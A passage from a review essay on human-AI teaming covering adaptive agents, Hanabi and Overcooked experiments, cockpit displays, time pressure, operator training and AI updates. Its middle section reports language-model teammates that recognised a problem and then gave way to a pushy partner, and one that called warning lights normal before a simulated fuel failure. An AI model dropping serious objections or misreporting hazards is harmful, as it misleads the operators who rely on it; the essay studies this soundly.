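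w → w × p^η, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

w → (1 − α)w + α/K

Here η sets how fast the agent learns, K is the number of styles, and α is the small share of the weight that the agent spreads evenly over all K styles. The agent then responds to the style with the most weight.

The second step keeps the agent from becoming too certain. Suppose there are two styles and η is 1. One style assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of the partner's actions, and the other assigns 0.2. After ten actions, the first step alone would give the first style about a million times the weight of the second. If the partner then switched to the second style, the agent would need 11 more actions to give that style the greater weight. With α at 0.1, the second style keeps about 7 per cent of the weight and has the greater weight two actions after the switch.

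Each of the 119 participants played three four-minute rounds, one with each of three agents. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent than with either of the two comparison agents, and people rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than one of them. The adaptive agent can adapt only to styles similar to those in its training. In a kitchen that forced a strict division of duties, it did worse with AI partners than the simplest agent.

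A statement such as "it flies to the nearest site" might be true of an adaptive agent with one pilot and false with another, so a pilot would need to know how the agent responds to what they do. An adaptive agent could also entrench a cautious plan. If the pilot avoids weapons, the agent's best response is probably to go after them, which gives the pilot even less reason to help. An agent that only adapts cannot tell the pilot that the plan is poor.

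### Do people need to be told?

One could object that people don't need to be told any of this, because they work out how to cooperate with an agent by playing alongside it, as the search game's control group largely did by the later rounds.

The card game Hanabi is a harder test, because playing well depends mostly on coordination. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. Together they build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with a rule-based agent and three with one that had learned by playing other AI agents, without being told which was which.

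Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people strongly preferred the rule-based one. They trusted it more and felt they understood it better. Training was meant to stop the learned agent from using "secretive conventions", signals that make sense only to agents trained the same way, but this did not always work. Some versions used a hint about colour to signal a discard of the fifth card, a convention that a person could discover only by watching for a long time. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some participants reported a low mental workload with this agent because they had given up trying to work with it, so a low workload rating can be a bad sign.

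These results only partly support the objection. Scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting. But the second set was with a different agent, so that improvement reflects learning about the game more than about a particular teammate. The rise over the three games with the same agent was weaker and just short of significance (p = 0.061). Hanabi also restricts what players can tell each other during play, but human players usually agree on conventions before they start and discuss the game afterwards.

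Scoring well with the learned agent did not make people prefer it either. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for the other agent. One of them scored 57 points in total with the learned agent and only 28 with the other. Self-rated experts judged the learned agent much more harshly than novices did, perhaps because it broke patterns the experts relied on.

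*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight. Some of the best-rated agents had learned to play through off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions, so learning itself was not the problem. Team scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the teamwork (0.20, excluding an agent that played at random).

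Much of participants' dissatisfaction with the agents seems to have come from moves that looked plainly bad. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know the card was unplayable. According to the researchers' regression, discarding cards known to be playable one percentage point more often would lower an agent's teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. That figure needs caution because, when playing with other AIs, no agent except the random one made such discards in more than about half a per cent of its moves.

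Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look like mistakes or explaining such moves to people beforehand. They did not test the second idea. It would be a good use of a short briefing, because operators are likely to misread a move that looks wrong but helps the team.

People seemed more flexible in the herding game in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-two students each worked with one of three agents to drive virtual cattle into a pen, without knowing how the agent chose its next animal. One agent followed rules derived from human herders, another had learned by playing with the rule-following agent, and the third had learned by playing with copies of itself. The rule-following agent behaved most like people in human pairs, and the self-play agent least. The students' own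 choices were about equally similar to those of human pairs whichever agent they had, except in trials with five animals. In those trials, the choices of students working with the agent trained with the rule-following one were less like those of human pairs than the choices of students working with the rule-following agent itself.

bin Kamruddin and colleagues conclude that people adapted to all three agents. But similar behaviour with different partners could also mean that the students herded much as they would have anyway and took little notice of the agent. The analysis compared their behaviour with that of human pairs and did not compare how quickly the teams finished, so it can't show whether any adapting helped.

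Experiments like these also tend not to compare people who were given a description of the agent with people who weren't. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), for instance, participants could not talk during play and had to infer how the agents behaved from their actions. No group received a description, so the study can show whether people manage without one, but not how much one would have helped. The objection is most convincing when the agent behaves sensibly, its actions are easy to see and early mistakes do little harm. It is weakest for private conventions, which people may give up on before they understand them.

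### Teammates that can state a plan and object to it

An agent built on a language model could help make the plan. In the search game it might have said, "I can't reach every weapon in time. Take the three in the south-east." That would have told the cautious pilots what they didn't know about its capacity, when they needed to know it. To do this, an agent has to notice that the plan is failing, say so, and stand by its suggestion long enough for the pilot to consider it.

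*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 240 tasks with scripted and AI teammates. In one task, based on a 1978 airliner accident, the model is a flight engineer. The captain is absorbed in a landing-gear problem and wants another fifteen minutes before starting the approach. The aircraft has 5,000 pounds of fuel and burns 220 pounds a minute, so it can fly for less than 23 minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 worked out the time remaining, refused to prepare landing figures for the captain's plan and told the captain to start descending within a couple of minutes. DeepSeek V4 Pro called the warning lights normal and prepared the figures, and an engine failed for lack of fuel.

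In another task, a ship is heading toward a hurricane and the model plays the chief mate. A junior officer has plotted the storm's position but is reluctant to share it after being rebuked for waking the captain. Claude Opus 5.5 got the plot by offering to make the call with the officer and take responsibility for it. Qwen 3.7 Max gave good reasons for waking the captain but made no such offer and never saw the plot. It then dropped its own recommendation and favoured holding course.

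Models often named the problem and then gave way. In 46 per cent of 5,415 failed runs, the model had recognised what was wrong before it failed, rising to 62 per cent for the leading companies' flagship models. In negotiation tasks, where the aim was the best total for both sides, those flagship models accepted a pushy teammate's weaker offer in 81 per cent of runs. The resulting deals still achieved 95 per cent of the best possible total on average, so giving way usually reduced the total only slightly. An operator should normally make the final decision anyway. The danger is that an agent may drop a serious objection so readily that the operator takes it for a minor one.

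Wu and colleagues had no human participants, so their results describe only the AI's side of the conversation. In *GPTNT* (2026), which uses a timed bomb-defusal game, human players talk aloud and can interrupt each other or act while their partner is still speaking, whereas the models exchange complete text messages. A pilot who has to wait for a written objection may fly into a weapon's range before it arrives.

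*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that teams of language models can settle on a wrong answer because members who disagree stay silent, or because they object and the others don't change their answer. Instructing agents to speak up reduces the silence but does little to stop objections from being ignored. A pilot who is satisfied with a steady 1,300 points could likewise hear the agent's objection and carry on.

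Talking can even strengthen a bad plan. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for language models, one pair of teammates who could chat agreed to build an extra command centre in all eight of their games on one map, and lost all eight. The researchers replayed three of the games and had another model edit the expansion plan out of the conversation, changing 16 messages. The teammates then used the chat to coordinate their attacks, and both had targeted 17 of the 56 enemy units they destroyed, compared with 1 of 24 for a team that could not talk. Three games is a small sample, but the change suggests that the agreement held them back more than the talking did.

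A pilot and a talking agent could agree at the start on when to abandon the plan. For example, the agent could take the weapons, but if more than five remain with 90 seconds to go, the pilot would take the nearest. Both would then have a reason to check the clock, and the agent could remind the pilot of the agreement without having to argue for the change. Nobody has yet tested whether such an agreement would have kept the search game's cautious pilots from settling for 1,300 points.

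## How much can an operator use while the clock is running?

An agreement to change plans with 90 seconds left works only if the pilot keeps checking the clock and counting weapons, and during those checks the pilot isn't watching their own aircraft. Reading anything about an AI teammate during a task also takes the operator's attention away from other work, so it is worth doing only if it saves more time than it takes.

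Suppose each look at a display takes c seconds. With probability p, the look changes what the operator does next, and each change saves s seconds on average. Looking then pays only if

p × s > c

For example, a pilot might need one second to check where the agent is heading, and save ten seconds by not flying to the same site. Checking saves time overall if it prevents more than one wasted trip in every ten checks. A diagram of the agent's rules that takes five seconds to read would have to prevent a wasted trip more than half the time. How often a check helps depends on the operator as well as the display, because someone who already expects the agent's next move gains nothing from reading a correct description of it. Checking can also be dangerous, because a pilot who looks away at the wrong moment may fly into a weapon's range.

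### Watching an agent and working beside it

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured the benefit and the drawback in separate experiments. Both used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The task was to build a four-level house from 89 pieces with help from an AI agent. The agent could gather wood and stone, make tools and planks, and put spare materials in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person couldn't talk to the agent or give it orders, but could see its view of the world next to their own.

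The agent chose its jobs with two decision trees, which are branching diagrams of questions that lead to a conclusion or an action. It used the first to infer whether the person was building, chopping or crafting, and the second to pick its next job based on that inference. Each tree had only four endings, but the second had a different version for each of five phases of the build.

Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. The first showed nothing about the agent's decisions. The second showed the agent's current state in a short status line, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed the agent's full decision trees and highlighted the branch in use.

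In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and asked SAGAT questions. The displays made no significant difference to level 1 awareness, presumably because the agent's view already showed where it was and what it was doing. Both the status line and the tree helped people understand the agent's decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree made them significantly better than people with no display at predicting what the agent would do next, or what it would do if the situation changed.

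The tree had an advantage on some of these questions because they asked what the agent took into account, which the tree listed. A larger limitation is that the participants only watched. They had no house to build, so reading the tree didn't take them away from other work.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house against the clock. Each person first built it alone while the agent stood idle, then three times with the agent's help, once with each display, in random order. They thought they were working with three different agents, but the program was always the same. They read a tutorial before the rounds with a status line or tree, and the tree tutorial included questions to check that they could read a tree.

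Everyone had also learned beforehand what the agent could and couldn't do, including that it couldn't build and would teleport if it got stuck. Since everyone had this information, any difference in results between the displays came from what they showed about the agent's actions and decisions. The instructions didn't compare the agent's abilities with each participant's, so the experiment can't show what knowing its relative strengths would have added.

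Participants varied widely in how fast they built alone, and Paleja and colleagues used that speed to divide them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts". The novices finished faster with the status line than with either the tree or no display. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no display. With the results for the status line and the tree combined, the experts took longer with a display than without one. Half the participants saw only how the agent chose its own job, and the other half also saw what it thought they were doing. Experts were slower with the fuller version, while for novices it made no significant difference.

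So the display that best helped spectators predict the agent did not measurably speed up the players who were building a house. The table uses invented figures to show how the same display could help one player and slow another.

| Display and player | Seconds per look (c) | Looks that change the plan (p) | Seconds saved by a change (s) | Average gain per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status line, novice | 1 | 20% | 10 | +1.0 s |
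| Status line, expert | 1 | 5% | 10 | −0.5 s |
| Tree, novice | 4 | 35% | 10 | −0.5 s |
| Tree, expert | 4 | 10% | 10 | −3.0 s |

Paleja and colleagues similarly suspect that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful agent would do, so the display mainly distracted them. This assumes that the experts kept looking at a display they didn't need, which eye tracking could confirm.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The researchers decided to split participants into novices and experts only after noticing that the solo building times fell into two clusters. Those times were recorded before anyone had used a display, so the displays could not have influenced who counted as an expert. But with groups this small, a few unusual participants could have produced the result. The p-values, calculated from the published statistics, are about 0.02 for the differences between displays among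 novices and about 0.04 for each of the two findings about experts. The "novices" also weren't beginners, and people still learning the controls might have had no attention to spare even for a status line.

The agent may have made information about it less useful. Paleja and colleagues had tuned it in a pilot study to be highly collaborative, so it probably seldom surprised anyone who knew the game. If the agent had had odd habits, the display might have helped experts more than it hindered them. The agent's rules also changed from phase to phase, so nobody could learn the tree once and then ignore it. In the search game, the rules stayed the same and a pilot could read them in advance. The Minecraft result is therefore a better argument against making people read changing rules while they work than against teaching them the rules.

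Participants rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate with the tree than with no display. Paleja and colleagues found similar opinions among novices and experts. A designer who relied on these ratings would probably have kept the tree, although it made nobody faster.

### Reading and changing the rules between rounds

If a lack of time to read were the only problem, people should do better when they can study the agent's rules during a break. In 2024, Paleja, Munje and colleagues tested this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, using a version of Overcooked, the cooking game described earlier. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the last round, so they could use the earlier rounds to experiment.

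One group saw the agent's decision tree between rounds, and another worked with the same agent without seeing it. Seeing the tree didn't measurably improve scores, even though it had only two or three endpoints and people read it with no clock running. With ten people per group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The players also couldn't give the agent orders, so they could use what they had read only by changing how they played.

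A third group could edit the tree between rounds, with no time limit, by adding or removing questions and changing what the agent did at each ending. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, their best scores were significantly higher than those of people who only saw the tree or never saw it, and they improved over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the two cooks to pass each other ingredients, editing brought no significant gain, and scores dropped after the first round before recovering.

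This suggests that knowing an agent's rules is more useful to people who can change them. An operator who reads that the agent always goes to the nearest site can work around that rule, but one who can edit the agent can replace it. Comparing best scores may exaggerate the benefit, though, because an edited agent plays differently in each round, and the best of four varied scores tends to be high even when the average isn't. The improvement over successive rounds is less likely to be exaggerated in this way.

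The fourth group's agent retrained itself between rounds on a recording of the person's play, then showed the person its new tree. These teams also improved in the optional kitchen, but their best scores were lower than those of people who edited the tree themselves. The agent could learn little from five minutes of retraining, and when retraining made it worse, the researchers restored the previous version.

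The fifth group had a different agent, a neural network trained with a wide range of partners, and saw nothing of how it worked. They did better than every other group in the kitchen with the barrier, and better than all but the editors in the optional one. Their agent was much stronger to begin with, averaging 295 points with its training partner in simulated games in the optional kitchen, compared with 171 for the agent that used a tree. These results support choosing an agent that plays better over one that people can read, unless operators can also change the rules. Neither agent was especially good, since two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408.

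Participants also disagreed about the editor, which some rated as good and others as poor. People who were already familiar with decision trees improved more than the rest. Editing is a reasonable task between missions, but a pilot in flight is poorly placed to do it.

### What a clock does to advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared people who were in a hurry with people who weren't, which neither of the previous studies did. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, with a short reason that was easy to check. Some people saw the recommendation before answering, while others had to answer first and could then change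 their minds. Time pressure came from two countdowns, one for the whole session and one suggesting a minute per alien, though there was no penalty for exceeding the minute.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked with and without the timers in alternating five-minute blocks. After working with the timers, they kept hurrying in the blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in the second experiment, each of 316 people had the timers either for the whole 20 minutes or not at all. The table gives the results without and then with timers. A second-best medicine counts as half right. The last column shows how often people gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one.

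| When the AI's advice appeared | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Matched a poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Before the person answered | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person answered | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People without the AI were much less accurate when they hurried, while people with it lost only about three percentage points of accuracy. Taking the AI's advice was evidently a good way to save time. But those who saw the recommendation first became significantly more likely to follow a poor one (p = 0.008).

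Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes do. By a rough calculation from these averages, people under time pressure who saw the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes, at one point per correct prescription. People who answered first would earn about 17, and people without the AI about 14. Those who saw the advice first would also miss about 7.6 points, compared with 5.2 for those who answered first. If the penalty for a missed point were more than about twice the reward for a correct one, making people answer first would be better. The harm from a pilot's mistake in choosing which site to classify next is well below that threshold, but the harm from a mistake in deciding whether to send an aircraft into a weapon's range may be above it.

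Slowing people down also seems to help some more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often copied poor recommendations early in the session tended to keep doing so. Under time pressure, having to answer before seeing the advice raised these people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. The others did about as well either way, but were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a display based on it.

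Other experiments show that time pressure doesn't always make people follow an AI more. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a case from the time they had to make their final decision. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task.

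People in a hurry may stick with whichever answer they have first, which would reconcile these results. They would take the AI's recommendation if it was already on the screen, and would have no time to reconsider if they had already chosen. Swaroop and colleagues explain the first effect by anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial figure or suggestion and adjust too little. The second effect doesn't fit their own results well, because people who answered before seeing the recommendation also copied poor recommendations slightly more often under time pressure. Those people had 20 seconds to reconsider, which may have been enough.

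*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested time pressure in a pathology task, in which participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its figure), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The difference is small. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5, so if time pressure does make people rely more on an AI, they may not notice.

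An agent that proposes a plan and waits for approval is much like an adviser who gives a recommendation before the operator has decided. A hurried operator will probably approve more of its plans, including bad ones. That is acceptable for most orders, because the operator can see the mistake and redirect the agent. When a choice has serious consequences and can't be reversed, the results suggest that the operator should choose before seeing the agent's proposal.

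### Displays in the cockpit

Professional pilots have far more practice than Minecraft players at dividing their attention. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation in which they had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, track a moving target and balance fuel tanks, all at the same time. When its estimate of the pilot's workload crossed a threshold, an automated system could take over any of these jobs, either on its own or with the pilot's approval. In half the sessions, a panel showed the estimate and the thresholds and let pilots adjust how the system made its decisions. In the other half, pilots had only the switches that showed which jobs were automated.

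Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness. They recommend hiding it by default and offering explanations in training or on request. Their published averages don't support that conclusion, though it would fit the Minecraft results well.

| Measure (higher is better) | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Projecting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
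| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |

On these figures, which average the two ways of handing over a job, the panel made only understanding worse. The confusion may come from the workload analysis, in which Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the efficiency scores so that a higher number meant more workload. After the reversal, the panel sessions have the lower numbers, which should mean less workload. But the reversal doesn't explain the projection scores, which the researchers did not reverse. The pilots rated their workload practically the same with and without the panel. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment shouldn't count as evidence for or against showing a system's reasoning in flight.

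The results on handing over control are clearer. Pilots understood the situation better when they made the decision themselves, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.64 when the system took over on its own (p < 0.001). One question was about which jobs had been automated during the previous round, which is easy to remember for someone who chose to automate them. An operator who makes these decisions may need less information on a display because they already know some of it. However, the pilots who decided for themselves were slightly worse at noticing the current state of the instruments (0.56 compared with 0.64).

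Another approach is to help the pilot decide where to look. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) studied this in a fighter cockpit. During live combat manoeuvres, participants did other combat tasks while an autonomous system appeared to fly the aircraft. They had to monitor it closely enough to stay safe without neglecting their own work. The study tracked their gaze and head position and compared flights with and without a system for calibrating attention. With the attention system, participants performed better on their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

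The experiment is one of the few conducted in a moving aircraft, and it measured the conflict that a pilot with an AI teammate faces. Results and workload both improved, which neither Minecraft display achieved for experts. The rise in trust is harder to judge because it is an improvement only if the autonomy deserved more trust than the pilots were giving it. The comparison tested help with attention rather than knowledge of the AI, so it can't show what the pilots needed to know about how the autonomy flew. But if the result holds up, it might be more useful to put some of the effort now devoted to explaining an agent's behaviour into telling operators when they can safely ignore the agent.

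### What to put where

None of these experiments compared a group given a fact in a briefing with a group shown the same fact on a screen, so deciding where each fact belongs takes some judgement. In most cases, it is enough to ask how long the fact stays true and whether the operator would do anything differently because of it.

| Information | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent's rule in a sentence, with its surprising exceptions | Before the task |
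| Its relative strengths and how much it can finish in the time available | Before the task |
| Which orders it can carry out | Before the task |
| What it is doing now and where it is going | On the display, in a few words or an arrow |
| Damage, a missed deadline or a change of rule | On the display, when it should change the plan |
| Formulas, full decision trees and internal mechanisms | Left out during the task |

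Facts that don't change can go in the briefing, where reading them doesn't distract from the task. A status line is a good place for the agent's current job because it takes about a second to read. It can help even an operator who knows the agent's rule perfectly, since they may not have seen what the agent just saw.

Some facts need to appear in both the briefing and the display. The search game's pilots could learn beforehand that the agent's aircraft was tougher than theirs, but after enough hits it might be the one closer to destruction. A pilot who remembered only the briefing would keep sending it after weapons. The display should show the aircraft's remaining health, ideally with a warning when the pilot should take over. Similarly, if an agent's rules change partway through, as in Minecraft, the operator can learn the phases in advance and then needs only a brief message when a new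 one begins.

Information left off the display during a task can still be available at other times. Engineers need the formulas to find faults, and operators who can edit an agent's rules need to see those rules between missions. During the task, though, reading a full decision tree takes attention away from everything else the operator could be looking at. The Minecraft experts' results are a reason to let people switch off even the status line once they can predict the agent without it, as long as warnings still appear.

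## Should operators read about the AI, practise with it, or both?

An operator can learn the stable facts about an agent from a document, from practice or from both. The evidence favours using both, but only indirectly. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, but none of their participants had both the document and practice with the agent. The case for combining them is that people learn different things from each.

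### What people learn from each

Practice is a poor way to learn about rare failures. If an agent mishandles one situation in 50, an operator who practises on 20 situations has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the failure. The operator would need about 150 situations for a 95 per cent chance, and seeing a single failure would rarely reveal the pattern behind it. A document can describe the failure in a sentence and state exact limits that an operator might never work out from watching.

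Practice is better for learning what the agent's behaviour looks like at full speed and how long the agent takes to carry out an order. It also lets people try things they would avoid when the result counts, which is probably why practice made pilots in the search game more willing to use Auto.

The readers may also have started slowly partly because they were still learning to direct the agent. Everyone in the search game had a training round, but only the practice group flew it with the agent, so the readers first applied what they had read in a round that counted. If this lack of practice slowed them, reading and practice together could help more than the separate results suggest.

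Operators who practise however they like may repeat the commands they already prefer and never see the agent's weak points. An instructor can set up the situations that cause rare failures, so an operator sees in half an hour failures that might otherwise take months to appear. But the instructor has to decide which situations to include.

### Choosing the lessons

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used an algorithm to make that choice. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages or pressed a button to let an AI answer instead. They couldn't see the AI's answer first, so they had to rely on what they knew of its abilities, as an operator does when giving an agent a job. The simulated AI got every question right on some topics and every question wrong on others.

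The algorithm picked the nine teaching examples that would most help a learner who treats each new question like similar ones they have seen. For each example, participants answered the question and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw two contrasting questions that marked the edge of the topic, and wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. After all nine examples, they answered 15 more questions without feedback, with their rules on the screen.

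Of the 50 people who had this training, 25 wrote accurate rules. They scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the other 25. The rules may not have caused the difference, since people who study examples carefully may also read passages carefully. The trained group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as an untrained group (57.6). The comparison put the trained group at a disadvantage, though, because the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

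Even people with accurate rules often failed to follow them. The AI correctly answered only about 53 per cent of the questions they handed to it, compared with the 47 per cent expected if they had handed over questions at random. But they scored 74 on the questions they kept, compared with 61 for people whose rules were inaccurate.

Half the participants had drawn the wrong lesson, so the next system gave people written rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people did a task alone and when they used the AI's answer. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people's habits made them less accurate, for example because they ignored the AI where it did better than they did. A language model described each group in plain English and revised the description whenever the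 algorithm found a case that didn't fit. In one example, "highways at night" became "uncongested highways at night" after the algorithm found a counterexample on a busy city street.

The researchers tested these lessons on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Everyone first read a short card about the AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

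| Who answered, and with what help | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI and on-screen recommendations | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042), and people took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. The lessons didn't help with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people needed them less there because the AI was far better than they were and its explanations often showed when it was unsure. The recommendations during the task on whether to use the AI's answer brought no significant gain on either task. They added about six seconds per exam question and may have lowered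 accuracy there (p = 0.10).

Whether the plain-language rules helped is less clear. Another group practised on traffic-light photographs chosen by a different algorithm, with feedback but no written rules, and scored 80.4 per cent. By a rough calculation, the difference between 80.4 and 82.6 per cent could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives reasonable support for practising on well-chosen cases with feedback, and weaker support for adding the rules.

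The card's flaw, which is easy to repeat, was that it gave accuracy by the number of traffic lights in the photograph: 90 per cent for more than five and 62 per cent for one to four. Participants had to decide whether there was a traffic light at all, so anyone who could count them did not need the AI. An operator can use a warning only if it refers to something they can see before making the decision, such as fog or an empty road.

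### General knowledge about AI

If a general course on AI were enough, it would save the work of preparing people separately for every agent. Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023), in *AI Knowledge*, tested this with a task in which people classified images and could delegate some to an AI. According to the summary in Pinski (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, training in AI literacy improved people's decisions about what to delegate, which led to better results.

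The benefit may come from what people learn about themselves. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) finds that the two main influences on delegation are how hard a case seems and what people believe about their own ability and the AI's. Fügener and colleagues found that people are poor judges of what they know. A course that taught people to question their own certainty could therefore help them work with any agent. General knowledge of how AI works may transfer less well, since people with AI experience had no clear advantage in understanding the search game's agent.

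General tests of AI knowledge may also fail to measure what people need to know on the job. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a course that taught 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics programme to use AI systems. Their scores on quizzes about the course rose significantly (p = 0.0002), but their scores on a general AI-literacy test did not (p = 0.28). The researchers also wrote questions set in naval situations, such as what would happen to a model that predicts landing-gear failures if engineers' repair reports were vague.

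On two of three practical tasks, scores on these questions correlated more strongly with performance (0.70 and 0.61) than general test scores did (0.24 and 0.43). On the third task, the general test had the stronger correlation (0.51 compared with 0.39). The analysis included only ten people, so these figures are at most a reason to try such questions elsewhere.

General knowledge about AI also goes out of date. Bogart and colleagues began with 30 questions from a test published in 2023 and dropped 17 as obscure, outdated or off topic. One of the dropped questions assumed that people are better than AI at proving theorems, and another assumed that a person could expose an AI by making ironic remarks.

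### Trading places

Human teams often prepare through cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotating people through each other's positions worked well (*The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, 1998). Marks, Sabella and colleagues ran two experiments with 45 and 49 teams (*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, 2002). Cross-training gave members a more similar understanding of how the team worked together, and better coordination accounted for the link between that understanding and performance. The two experiments gave different results on how thorough the training had to be.

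*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000) examined lighter versions of cross-training, in which members learned about each other's roles without taking them over. In 45 teams flying a helicopter simulation, the accuracy of members' mental models predicted how well they coordinated, but the similarity of those models did not. This finding is encouraging for work with a fixed-rule agent, because the agent has no model of its operator to match.

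*Human-robot cross-training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) reports an experiment with 36 people in which a person and a robot learned a shared plan by repeatedly swapping roles. This significantly improved team performance and people's trust in the robot compared with standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from rewards. In an earlier experiment, *Human-Robot Interactive Planning Using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012), people also felt that the robot acted more in line with their preferences (p = 0.01). But the robot was learning from the person at the same time, so the gains may come more from the robot's learning than from the person's.

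In the search game, a pilot could fly the agent's tougher aircraft for a practice round. They would learn how many hits it can take and how long weapons take to identify, and might discover that one aircraft can't identify them all in four minutes. Pilots who later left all the weapons to the agent lacked that knowledge. The practice round would teach the pilot nothing about how the agent picks its targets, because the pilot would be picking them. Cross-training therefore looks better suited to teaching relative strengths than decision rules, though nobody has tested it in this game.

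Better understanding may still not improve results. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which structured learning between person and robot improved people's understanding but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. The paper's own proposal, in which people and AI systems keep learning from each other throughout a mission, has so far had only a simulated trial.

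### When the agent changes

An update to an agent can make an operator's knowledge wrong, however they acquired it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update can make an AI more accurate and the team worse, if the new version fails where people have learned to trust it. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

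compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

The assembly-line game described earlier shows how a better AI can do harm. A player earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for checking. Suppose there are 100 objects, 20 of them small circles. The old AI gets all the small circles wrong and everything else right, so an experienced player checks the small circles and accepts the other 80 answers. The table shows what happens after two hypothetical updates if the player keeps doing this.

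| Version | Other objects right (of 80) | Small circles right (of 20) | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings with the old habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 0 | 80% | n/a | $3.20 |
| Update A | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | $3.20 |
| Update B | 70 | 20 | 90% | 87.5% | $1.20 |

The two updates make the AI equally accurate, but B cuts earnings by almost two-thirds because its ten new errors are all on objects the player no longer checks. Telling the player only that the AI is now 90 per cent accurate wouldn't solve the problem. If they accepted every answer, they would earn $2.00 with either update, which is less than before. They could earn $3.60 if they knew exactly where the new version fails.

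Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in three high-stakes domains. Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors when training the new version:

total penalty = ordinary errors + λ × errors on cases the old version got right

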